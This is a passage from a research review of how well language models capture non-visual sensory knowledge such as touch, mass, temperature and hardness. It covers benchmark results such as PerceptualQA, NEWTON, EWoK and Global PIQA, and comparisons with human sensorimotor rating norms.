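Larger models clearly did better on touch, unlike OPT on mass. Within the Llama family, scores rose 16.5 points between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, but only 3 more points between 70 billion and 405 billion. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters ranged from 38% to 72.5%, a wider spread than between the smallest and largest Llama, so how their developers trained them must also matter a lot.

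On the 100 touch questions, a difference of two points in either direction could easily be luck, especially since people answered only a quarter of the questions, so the scores don't show that Claude knows more about touch than people do or that GPT-4o knows less. The results weakly suggest that touch is still harder for models than the other non-visual senses. It was the weakest of the four for 21 of the 24 models, whereas people did slightly worse on taste than on touch.

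### The remaining gap is mostly spatial

Claude had the highest overall score of any model, 69.04%, compared with 86% for people. Five in every seven questions are visual, so these dominate the total, but they cover very different tasks. On colour attributes, such as how the hue of burgundy differs from that of red, the text-only Qwen-Max scored 85% and people scored 66%. On questions that require imagining letters, digits and other symbols being rotated or cut, no model scored above 44.75%, while people scored 93%. People also did much better than the best model on the positions of body parts (90% to 54%) and on geometric shapes (89% to 57.25%).

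No model answered correctly when asked which way the opening of the lower part faces if you cut the digit 3 in half horizontally. Claude answered "up", but the correct answer is "left", as a quick drawing shows.

Yang and colleagues point out that questions like this require reasoning about an object after it has changed, whereas most non-visual questions compare several familiar things as they are. This makes it hard to conclude that models have learned more about touch than about sight. A comparable touch question could be whether a folded wet towel feels stiffer than the same towel unfolded and dry, which might also be difficult for models.

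The answer format may also have lowered the models' scores. Yang and colleagues gave the models an example in which the chosen option comes before the explanation, so a model that followed it had to choose before writing out any reasoning. Lehmann and colleagues found that written reasoning made models' choices more consistent with their own knowledge. It would probably help even more with questions that take several steps, so the spatial scores are better read as a measure of quick answers.

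### Adding pictures helped only a little

Six of the vision-language models that Yang and colleagues tested have a close text-only relative. They compared four of these pairs on PerceptualQA. In each pair, the vision-language version scored higher overall, by an average of 2.32 points. Their published scores give the following gains on touch alone.

| Text model | Touch | Vision-language version | Touch | Gain |
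|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.0 | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 49.0 | 11.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.5 | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 66.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 62.0 | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 64.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 84.0 | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | 86.5 | 2.5 |

Only Vicuna gained much, and it started far behind. The result for the smaller Qwen2 pair depends on which text model is used for comparison. Qwen2-7B is the plain language model, but its vision-language counterpart was also trained on instructions. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the text-only version trained on instructions, scored 68% on touch, 4 points above the vision-language model. It also scored higher on touch in Chinese, by 73% to 71.5%.

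The remaining gains could come from extra instruction training as easily as from pictures. They are much smaller than the 12-point lead in VEC's caption experiment, part of which may have come from the scoring. Vicuna's result suggests that pictures may help most when the text model has learned very little, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, training the finished model a little further on 1,120 of the questions, and tested it on the other 280. Its overall accuracy rose from 58.21% to 79.29%, and its touch accuracy from 80% to 95%. A random fifth of the 100 touch questions would be about 20. If the test set had exactly 20, which fits both touch scores, the model went from 16 right answers to 19.

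The model's score on colour attributes rose from 57.14% to 100%. People agree with the official answers to those questions only two-thirds of the time, so a perfect score suggests that the model learned how the question writers thought about colour, and it may have done the same with touch.

The same data did not improve three small Qwen2 models, which all stayed between 45% and 49%. However, they had little chance to learn. The reported settings imply about 210 updates at a low learning rate, which was still rising to its full value during the first 100. Yang and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters, to save computing power.

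### What word vectors show

Their other test, SensoryVec, looks at a model's internal vectors instead of its answers. It consists of 349 triples of sensory adjectives, each with a word, a synonym and an antonym, such as "small", "little" and "big". The model gets a triple right if

cos(small, little) > cos(small, big)

so that the synonym's vector is closer than the antonym's. Guessing would get 50%. For each triple, Yang and colleagues prepared three sentences that suit all three adjectives, and averaged the vectors over these sentences.

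By this measure, the old BERT model did best, with 72.21%. CLIP got 71.06%, or four fewer correct triples. The newer language models with 7 billion parameters scored between 57% and 68%, and GPT-2 was at chance. Training on pictures made no real difference in the newer pairs, where the two models in each pair scored within one point of each other, but VisualBERT scored 8 points lower than BERT.

This is weak evidence that BERT knows more about the senses than Mistral-7B does, because many of the errors have to do with how people use words. Most models placed "dry" closer to "wet" than to "waterless", and "unwrinkled" closer to "wrinkled" than to "smooth". Opposites appear in similar sentences, whereas people rarely use "waterless" to describe something like a towel. The last-layer vectors of a next-word model also serve mainly to predict the following word, and many of the same words can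 follow "dry" and "wet". A model with such vectors could easily still answer correctly that a wet towel is heavier than a dry one.

### Asking GPT-4.1 which object is heavier

PerceptualQA mixes weight with other tactile properties. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) checks mass more directly. To label the properties of about 300 objects for a study of robot-control models, Xu asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "Which is more X?" about pairs of named objects. GPT-4.1 received each pair in both orders, which cancels any preference for the object that comes first.

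Xu then turned the answers into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank chess players from the results of their games. It gives every object a score *s* such that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)))

so two objects with equal scores would each win half of the time. An occasional wrong answer does little damage to the ranking, because each object takes part in many comparisons.

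To see how far the labels could be trusted, Xu compared GPT-4.1's individual judgments with existing data:

| Property | Agreement | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.97 | people's size ratings |
| Mass | about 0.84 | measured weights |
| Fragility | 0.81 | people's judgments |
| Deformability | 0.79 | people's judgments |

These figures are balanced accuracies, so chance is 0.5. GPT-4.1's 0.84 for mass is probably the closest thing to a modern VEC score. It is far above OPT's 50%, but the model still got roughly one comparison in six wrong. Some of those pairs may have been nearly equal in weight, since Xu doesn't mention a minimum difference like VEC's 1 lb. A name is also a poor guide to the weight of a particular object, since a "mug" could be thin plastic or thick stoneware.

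Xu accepts the labels because every figure is above 0.70, the minimum agreement between people required to keep a label in the fragility and deformability data. But that threshold is little evidence of how well people would do on the same pairs. Without a human score for mass, 0.84 is not enough to determine whether GPT-4.1 is worse than people. Xu had no reference data for friction and used GPT-4.1's answers without checking them. The properties did not include temperature or hardness.

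### Wider tests of physical common sense

Researchers had already been testing models on everyday physics for years, usually with weight or hardness as one topic among many. The early results look poor, though some of them reflect the form of the questions more than what the models knew.

In *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) gave models a practical goal and two possible methods, only one of which works. In one question, the goal is to separate an egg yolk from the white using a plastic bottle. The correct method is to squeeze the bottle, hold it against the yolk and then stop squeezing, which creates suction that lifts the yolk. The wrong method is to keep squeezing, which creates no suction. People got 94.9% of the questions right. The best of three models, RoBERTa, got 77.1% after training on about 16,000 similar questions, and BERT got 66.8%. BERT was at a disadvantage because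 Bisk and colleagues had used it to find and remove questions that were easy to answer from their style.

PIQA's questions cover so many topics that it's hard to tell what a wrong answer means. *PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) is much narrower, with 18,736 questions generated from 14 templates. Its mass questions use just six objects: a leaf, a coin, an egg, an apple, a brick and a microwave. In one template, four of these hit identical hockey pucks at the same speed, and the model must pick the one whose puck slides furthest. In the other, two objects sit on a seesaw, and the model must pick the one whose side goes down (or up). Both templates have four answer options, so Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues put chance at 25%.

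Models averaged 36.5% on mass, their second-best result out of ten concepts, but a model could score that well without knowing anything about mass. The seesaw text, as printed, mentions only two of the four options, so a model that picked at random from the objects mentioned would get 50% on the seesaw and 25% on the pucks, or 37.5% on average.

The models were also very sensitive to the order of the objects in the text. T5 was right 52.4% of the time when the correct object came first and 1.9% when it came third. GPT-2 XL's accuracy on mass differed by 43.5 points between questions with opposite wording, such as "longest" and "shortest". Across all concepts, the best model without training on question answering answered 31.8% of questions correctly, and making T5 48 times larger added only about 6 points. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues concluded that even much more text would probably bring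 only marginal improvements. The Llama results on touch are evidence against this forecast, although they come from a different test.

The clearest example of how much the form of a question can matter is on hardness. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *NEWTON*, collected people's judgments of more than 700 household objects on eight properties, and used them to generate 160,000 questions. To test surface hardness, they asked how well an object resists scratches and bruises, with low, moderate and high as the options. They also asked true-or-false questions about hardness, and had models pick the hardest or softest of four objects. GPT-4's scores, in percent, differed greatly between these formats:

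| Property | Rate one object | True or false | Pick one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface hardness | 47.1 | 66.8 | 84.8 |
| Softness | 59.5 | 78.0 | 91.7 |
| Stiffness | 8.0 | 61.7 | 73.8 |

GPT-4 could usually pick out the stiffest of four objects, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, but its ratings alone would suggest that it knew almost nothing about stiffness. One likely reason for the poor ratings is that Wang and colleagues kept only objects that people had placed at one end of the scale, so a cautious answer of "moderate" was always wrong. They list excessive caution among the models' typical errors.

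Across all eight properties, GPT-4 scored 49.7% on the ratings and people scored 84.4%. The human figure measures how much the raters agreed with each other. If the scoring worked as Wang and colleagues describe, a model that always gave the majority answer would also have scored about 84%, so GPT-4 was closer to the maximum than 49.7% suggests.

Some models also scored well by luck. Flan-T5-Base, with 250 million parameters, beat GPT-4 on elasticity by 79.8% to 51.3%. But it scored 6.1% on brittleness, the same as four other models, which suggests that all five gave one answer for every object. A model that does this can score very well on a property where most objects fall at the same end.

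GPT-4 did best when the question described a practical situation without naming the property. It scored 96.8% when asked which of four objects to use to hammer in a nail, and 87.7% over nine such situations. Scores on these situations also rose steadily with size in the Flan-T5 family, from 29.8% for the smallest model (80 million parameters) to 54.2% for the largest (3 billion). The family's scores on the ratings showed no trend with size.

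Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, found a way around the fixed preferences that may have spoiled OPT's mass scores. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences. In an item on materials, the contexts are that someone can or cannot see through an object, and the targets are that the object is transparent or opaque. The model gets full marks if

P(*T*₁ | *C*₁) > P(*T*₁ | *C*₂) and P(*T*₂ | *C*₂) > P(*T*₂ | *C*₁)

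where *T*₁ is the target that fits context *C*₁, and *T*₂ the one that fits *C*₂. Each comparison involves the same target sentence, so it doesn't matter if the model finds "transparent" a more probable word than "opaque".

Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The best model scored 80% across 11 areas of knowledge, and people scored 95%. Models found spatial relations hardest, averaging 62%, followed by physical relations such as "bigger than". They did best on social interactions, at 86%. So models already had the difficulty with space that Yang and colleagues found, even on much simpler questions about what is to the left of what.

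### Where the models of 2026 stand

The best evidence on newer models comes from *Global PIQA* (2025), a test by more than 350 researchers, with results since added for models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One part has 103 four-option questions, translated into 131 languages and dialects. Its writers drew on PIQA, PROST and EWoK, so it's a rough successor to all three, though it also includes some questions about time and counting. The other part has 100 two-option questions for each of 136 languages and dialects, and many of these questions are about local food and customs.

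Some commercial models averaged over 90% on both parts. At least one model reached 90% on the translated questions in 125 of the 131 languages. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, the best of the open-weight models (which anybody can download), got 82.4% on the translated questions and 84.9% on the local ones. Open-weight models improved steadily with size up to about 30 to 40 billion parameters, then levelled off.

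The remaining failures depend heavily on language. Gemma 4 averaged 88.1% on the translated questions in European languages and 60.5% in those of Sub-Saharan Africa. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, the best model scored 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The physics is the same in every language, so the lower scores probably come mostly from trouble processing the question rather than gaps in physics. Translation also causes some difficulty. The researchers dropped a question about melting and dissolving sugar, partly because at least 25 of the languages use one verb for both.

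None of this isolates mass, temperature or hardness. For temperature, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) includes 1,000 text items on whether something will melt or freeze in given surroundings, alongside questions from NEWTON and PROST. The melting and freezing items are useful because VEC's temperature set only compares typical temperatures. But they can be answered with just a melting point and a thermometer reading, and people learn about melting points from books as well as from experience.

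### Recall, memorised answers and inference

A text question about a familiar object can't show how a model reached the correct answer. If a model correctly picks the pineapple as the fruit with the roughest skin, its training data may have stated that pineapples are rough and pears are smooth, or included this very question with its answer. The model may also have inferred the answer from other information, such as what the fruits look like and what people say about peeling them.

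Yang and colleagues tried to avoid testing simple recall by choosing facts that people rarely write down. They relied on their own judgement and did not search any training data, and it seems doubtful that all the facts are rare. Plenty of cookery writers, for example, must have mentioned a pineapple's rough skin. Recalling such facts is a legitimate success if the question is whether text is enough to learn about touch. It is a problem only if one takes the score as evidence that the model could answer questions about an object nobody has written about.

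It is a problem if models have memorised the test items, and this becomes more likely as a test gets older. PerceptualQA is public, so later models may have trained on it. Ivanova and colleagues put EWoK behind an access form and its templates in password-protected files to keep out automated scrapers, though they admit this isn't foolproof.

Training can raise a model's score even on questions it has not seen. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on NEWTON's direct questions about properties, and it got better at NEWTON's questions about practical situations, which it had not seen. They interpret this as improved physical reasoning. But both kinds of question use the same 700 or so objects, so BERT could have learned which ones are stiff or soft. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained a model on PIQA and then tested it on PROST, which has different objects and a different style, its score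 went down.

To test inference, a researcher needs objects whose properties the model hasn't already learned. EWoK's software can replace object names with invented words such as "florp". The researcher could then say that a florp sank into a cushion and a second object did not, and ask which is heavier. The model would have to use the description to answer.

*AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026) uses a similar test based on the game twenty questions. The player asks about an object's physical properties to work out what it affords, meaning what it can do or what one can do with it. People succeeded in 64.2% of games, while models' success ranged from 3.1% to 56.0%, depending on the answer. Models did fairly well when a single property settled the answer, as with letting light through (51.4%). They managed only 3.8% for sinking in water, which depends on what the object is made of, whether it's hollow and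 whether it soaks up water. A player can't work out whether a steel bowl floats just from knowing that steel is heavy. The models' figures seem to pool strong and weak models, so the best ones may do considerably better, but the figures are far below the scores on questions about familiar objects.

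## Rating studies: how strongly words are tied to the senses and the body

Rating studies compare a model's output with people's average ratings of how strongly they experience things through touch, smell, the hand and other senses or parts of the body. Unlike questions about toasters and pineapples, these ratings have no right answers.

The ratings describe how people experience something, not its properties. A high touch rating for "stone" would mean that people know stones partly by feeling them. It would not mean that stones are heavy, cold or hard, and "feather" could get the same rating. A model could therefore match people's ratings perfectly and still give the wrong answer about which of the two is heavier, or give both weights correctly and still rate the words badly.

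### What people rate

The Lancaster norms are the largest set of average ratings for English. In *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019) collected ratings of 39,707 words and short phrases from 3,500 people. The ratings covered six senses: touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision and interoception (sensations inside the body, such as hunger). They also covered actions with five parts of the body: the hand or arm, the foot or leg, the mouth or throat, the rest of the head, and the torso. According to *Sensorimotor distance*, people answered on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly), and their ratings were highly consistent for every sense and body part.

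Lynott and colleagues asked about each sense separately because people who rate sensory experience as a whole tend to neglect some senses, including touch. Each list started with the same few words to show people how to use the scale. In the lists about the senses, these words included "echo", which is strong in only one sense, and "account", which is weak in all of them.

These norms use a single touch scale for mass, temperature and hardness, together with texture, wetness and anything else people can feel. Weight may also affect the ratings for the hand and arm, since people use them to lift things.

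Many words have several meanings, which is another complication. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, collected ratings for 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each, so that people rated a "wooden table" and a "data table" separately. They found that ratings of a word on its own probably reflect its most common meaning. If a model's rating is based on a different meaning, it will differ from people's ratings for reasons unrelated to touch.

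### Four models compared with people

The best-known comparison is by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used 4,442 words that appear both in the Lancaster norms and in the Glasgow norms, for which 829 people rated 5,553 words in other ways. From the Glasgow norms they took seven dimensions:

- valence (how good or bad something is)
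- arousal (how exciting or calming)
- dominance (how much in control the word makes you feel)
- size
- association with male or female behaviour
- concreteness
- imageability (how easy something is to imagine)

They call these "non-sensorimotor" because the questions don't mention a particular sense or movement. The list includes size, which people learn about by looking at and handling objects, so the label fits the questions better than the knowledge needed to answer them.

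Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google, running each four times. They kept the instructions close to those people had received, but asked how far "human beings" experience a word through the senses or through movement, because the model kept replying that it had no body when asked about its own experience. The models therefore predicted what people would report, instead of reporting their own experience as the human participants had.

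The main measure was the Spearman rank correlation. It puts the words in order by the model's ratings and again by people's, and compares each word's two positions. If *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two positions of word *i*, and there are *n* words without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The result is 1 if the orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Only the order matters, so a model that rates every word one point too high still scores 1.

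GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for valence and for concreteness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hand and arm. To test the difference across all dimensions, Xu and colleagues compared each of a model's seven non-sensorimotor correlations with each of its eleven sensory and motor ones. The statistic *U* counts how many of these 77 pairs have a higher non-sensorimotor correlation. *U* was 65 for GPT-4, 67 for GPT-3.5, 76 for PaLM and 77 for Gemini, so Gemini's lowest non-sensorimotor correlation was higher than its highest sensory or motor one. The paper gives Gemini's effect size as 0.10, which looks like a misprint for 1.00, the result of the usual formula (2*U*/77 − 1) when *U* is 77.

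People also disagree with one another, perhaps more about some dimensions than others. To allow for this, Xu and colleagues compared each run of a model with individual people, and individual people with each other. They then counted the combinations of model and dimension for which they found no evidence that the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other.

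| Domain | Cases | Model not shown to be worse than another person |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

The fall is steep, but GPT-4 had all six of the sensory and motor successes, including touch and the hand and arm. On those two dimensions, its ratings agreed with individual people's slightly better than people's ratings agreed with each other. The title's claim that models fail to recover sensorimotor features therefore fits the other three models much better than it fits GPT-4.

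It is a fairly low standard to require that a model agree with one person as well as another person does. Individual ratings contain personal quirks and careless answers, so a model that gives roughly the average opinion can easily agree with people better than a typical person does. This makes GPT-4's successes less impressive and the other models' failures more notable. The sensory and motor comparisons also used far fewer pairs of people (105 and 196 per dimension, against 22,730), so a worse model should have been harder to detect.

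### Comparing the pattern of ratings

Correlations on single dimensions can miss how the dimensions combine. Pasta and roses might both get high ratings for smell, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. Xu and colleagues therefore also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which tests whether two raters treat the same pairs of words as alike or different.

Suppose a person and two models rate three words for touch and hearing. The numbers are invented.

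| Word | Person (touch, hearing) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow | 4, 0 | 5, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Brick | 4, 1 | 5, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Thunder | 0, 4 | 1, 5 | 1, 3 |

The next step is to calculate how far apart each rater puts each pair of words. For words *x* and *y*, the distance is

*d*(*x*, *y*) = √[ (*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² ]

with one squared difference for each dimension.

| Pair | Person | Model A | Model B |
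|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow and brick | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Brick and thunder | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Pillow and thunder | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.0 |

The last step is to correlate the lists of distances. Model A's distances correlate perfectly with the person's (ρ = 1), although all its ratings are one point higher. Model B puts the pillow closer to thunder than to the brick, and its correlation with the person is −0.5. Xu and colleagues put all the dimensions on a common scale, then made the same comparison using six senses, five parts of the body or seven non-sensorimotor dimensions.

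They summarise the result as a fall in similarity from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor, but the decline is uneven for both companies' models. For the two OpenAI models, the sensory similarities were only about 0.02 lower than the non-sensorimotor ones, and the motor similarities were about 0.21 lower. For the two Google models, the sensory and motor similarities were both more than 0.2 lower than the non-sensorimotor ones and did not differ significantly from each other.

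Part of the motor result may come from disagreement among the human raters, since ratings that people don't agree on are harder for a model to match. In Trott and Bergen's study, a person's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at 0.64 for the senses but only about 0.5 for actions. Xu and colleagues' comparison with individual people takes this disagreement into account, but their RSA does not, because it compares people only with models and not with each other.

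### Did images make the difference?

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. Xu and colleagues used this difference to look for an effect of visual training. For each of the 18 dimensions, they measured how closely people's ratings were related to their ratings for vision. The relation was strong for imageability (0.69) and concreteness (0.62), fairly strong for touch, and almost absent for taste (0.01). They then checked whether each company's newer model had improved most on the dimensions most closely related to vision.

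Closeness to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and for 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Xu and colleagues suggest that what a model learns from images may also apply to related senses such as touch, as happens in people.

But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than images, and some of the dimensions far from vision had little room for improvement. GPT-3.5 already reached 0.90 on valence, for example. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed comparably to GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone, so images can't be necessary to reach GPT-4's overall level of agreement.

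In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) compared models with people more closely by having four OpenAI models rate 3,611 Lancaster words ten times each. GPT-4 handles text and images, and GPT-4o also handles sound and video. The table gives the rank correlations between the models' ratings and people's average ratings.

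| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Vision | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Interoception | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

GPT-4o's ratings were no closer to people's than GPT-4's overall, and were clearly further away on vision and touch. The model with more kinds of input did not give better ratings here, but OpenAI has not published enough about either model to show what else changed.

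The human column in this table understates how well people agree, which makes GPT-4 look closer to human on touch than it is. The column compares two random groups of ten raters, whereas Lee and colleagues compared the models with the average of all the raters, which is more reliable. The usual correction for halving a group, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), raises the human figure for touch from 0.76 to about 0.86, which widens the gap between GPT-4 and people from 0.06 to about 0.16.

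GPT-3.5's negative correlation for touch is probably due to it rating nearly every word high, which left little room to distinguish words like "pillow" from words like "theory". Its average touch rating was 3.97 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for people, and touch was the strongest sense for 41% of the words, compared with 2.5% for people. GPT-4o also rated touch too high, at 2.26 on average.

### Similarity within a single sense

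An earlier study seems to contradict Xu and colleagues. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge how similar two colours, sounds or tastes are. The models received written descriptions, such as the code that a web page uses for a colour, along with a few example pairs and people's ratings of them. The best correlations with people's judgments were:

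| Domain | Best correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

Timbre is what makes a violin sound different from a flute on the same note. These are Pearson correlations, which use the ratings themselves instead of their order. Marjieh and colleagues had measured how well people agree on two of the domains, finding 0.95 for pitch and 0.63 for consonants, and GPT-4 came close on both. The models' judgments also reproduced known patterns, such as people's tendency to hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar.

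The two studies can both be right because they tested different things. Marjieh and colleagues tested whether a model knows, for example, how colours relate to each other, while Xu and colleagues tested whether it knows how much people experience a pillow, a theory or a thunderstorm through touch. Marjieh and colleagues' six domains also did not include touch, weight or temperature.

Pitch, loudness and colour have the three highest correlations, and they are also the three domains with numerical descriptions (hertz, decibels and colour codes). A model can identify an octave from the numbers alone, because 880 is twice 440. GPT-4's explanations of its ratings for notes in a 2:1 ratio correctly mentioned octaves in 10 of 13 cases. Marjieh and colleagues tried to rule out the simplest shortcuts. They shifted the frequencies slightly away from standard notes, and GPT-4's correlation for pitch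 rose to 0.95. When they replaced the colour codes with ordinary colour names, its correlation for colour fell only to 0.79, so the codes helped but were not essential.

Temperature would be easy to add to this kind of test, but the questions might be too easy. A model asked how similar water at 10 °C and at 50 °C feels could answer fairly well by subtracting one number from the other. Softness would be more interesting, because people rarely use a number to describe how soft a cushion is.

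The colour results are also evidence against Xu and colleagues' explanation, although they concern colour similarity and not touch. GPT-4 did no better with pictures of the colours (0.77) than with their names. Its lead over the average of the two older models was about the same for colour (0.15) as for pitch (0.16) and taste (0.16). Marjieh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 probably improved because of richer training on text.

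In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a comment on Xu and colleagues' study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) accept the study's main conclusion but ask how deeply sensory experience is already embedded in language. If it is deeply embedded, they point out, the distinction between learning from words and learning from the senses becomes less clear. They also suggest testing models that have learned from sounds or smells, to find out which senses add something that language and vision don't.

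Simple word statistics contain a good deal of the information in these ratings. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, predicted the Lancaster ratings from word vectors, including those of Word2Vec, an older method that learns from which words appear near each other. For words outside the training set, the predictions nearly halved the average squared error compared with always guessing the average rating, and the improvement was significant for all 11 dimensions. For invented words, which have a spelling but no history of use, their predictions for touch had no significant relation to people's choices.

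### Training a model on people's ratings

If the information is already in the model, a little training might be enough to bring it out. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They trained one version on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 English words, a second on Dutch ratings, which cover the six senses but not actions, and a third on questions from PerceptualQA, the multiple-choice test by Yang and colleagues. They then had all the versions rate 1,572 words that were not in the training set.

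| Training | Correlation with people on touch (English words) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| English ratings | 0.83 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.77 |
| PerceptualQA | 0.53 |

The benefit of training carried over well between the two languages. For English words, training on English ratings raised the RSA similarity to people across all dimensions from 0.19 to 0.72, and training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58. For Dutch words, training on English ratings raised it from 0.13 to 0.64. The Dutch-trained version also improved on actions, although its training included no action ratings. Its correlation for the hand reached 0.68, but the size of that gain is unclear because the paper gives the starting value as 0.51 in one place and 0.14 in another.

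Training on PerceptualQA helped much less. Ratings for touch improved, but on 5 of the 11 dimensions, including hearing and smell, the model did no better than before. PerceptualQA has questions on both of those senses, so training on facts about a sense did not reliably improve ratings for it.

Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves models towards "more embodied, grounded patterns". This is doubtful if grounding means a link to perception or action, as it does for Friedrich and colleagues, because the model received only words and numbers during fine-tuning.

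A more modest explanation is that the model learned what the question means and how people use the scale. For example, it is unclear whether people experience "argument" by seeing, and a few thousand examples show the model how people rate such words. This would explain why the benefit carries over to Dutch, where the scale is the same, and why training on PerceptualQA, which has no scale, helps much less. The untrained model's answers also seem to depend heavily on the test. Its correlation for vision was −0.08 in this study, whereas Lee and colleagues got 0.33 from the same version of GPT-4o-mini with different instructions and words.

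But learning to use a scale can't fully explain the result if that means only shifting the ratings up or down, because a shift leaves the order of the words unchanged and the training changed it a great deal. To rank 1,572 new words almost as people do, the model must have used information about them from its original training. The result therefore suggests that low correlations in rating studies partly reflect how a model answers, and that text contains more information about touch than those correlations indicate.

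A better test of whether the training improved the model's understanding of touch would be to train a model only on ratings and see whether it also gets better at telling which of two objects is heavier or softer. If it did, it would have learned more than how to use the rating scale. Wu and colleagues report no such result.

### The models of 2026

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions. For some of these models, the table gives the Pearson correlations between their ratings and people's. The sensory column averages colour, visual form, touch, hearing, and taste or smell. The motor column covers only self-motion.

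| Model | Sensory | Motor | All 14 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | −0.16 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

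Two groups of people would correlate at about 0.87 on average over the 14 dimensions, so the best models are fairly close to that level. The sensory weakness that Xu and colleagues found has largely disappeared. All four leading models in the table did better on the senses than on emotions and thoughts. Sensory scores also rose sharply with model size within the Gemma and Llama families.

Models are still weak on movement, and larger ones aren't reliably better. But self-motion is one of 14 dimensions and has little to do with hands or lifting, so it can't show whether the same models would still misjudge how strongly "hammer" is tied to the hand and arm.

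The high sensory scores also need some caution, because the nouns range from concrete to abstract and a model can get a decent correlation for touch just by rating objects high and ideas low. When Chlapanis and colleagues kept only the more abstract half of the words, the models' average over the 14 dimensions fell from 0.63 to 0.54, mostly because of drops on individual sensory dimensions. The human figure fell in the same proportion, so the models did no worse relative to people.

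The gap was much larger when the models had to come up with properties themselves. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns and asked for four things that came to mind for each. The instructions gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example for "sympathy". Another model sorted the answers into four categories: things one can sense or do, internal states, social situations, and verbal associations. The researchers then compared how often models and people gave answers in each category for each word.

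No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.38, whereas two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. GPT-5.4 reached 0.30, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer internal states than people did. They mentioned sensory and motor properties about as often as people did, but for different words.

In this experiment, German speakers saw German words while the models saw English translations, which could explain some of the difference. But a second experiment with English speakers gave almost the same result for abstract words (the best model scored 0.37 and people scored 0.92), so translation is probably not the main reason. To check that the two tasks were comparable, Chlapanis and colleagues looked at 93 words that appeared in both the rating and listing experiments. On average, the models reached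 78% of the human level when rating these words and 32% when listing their properties.

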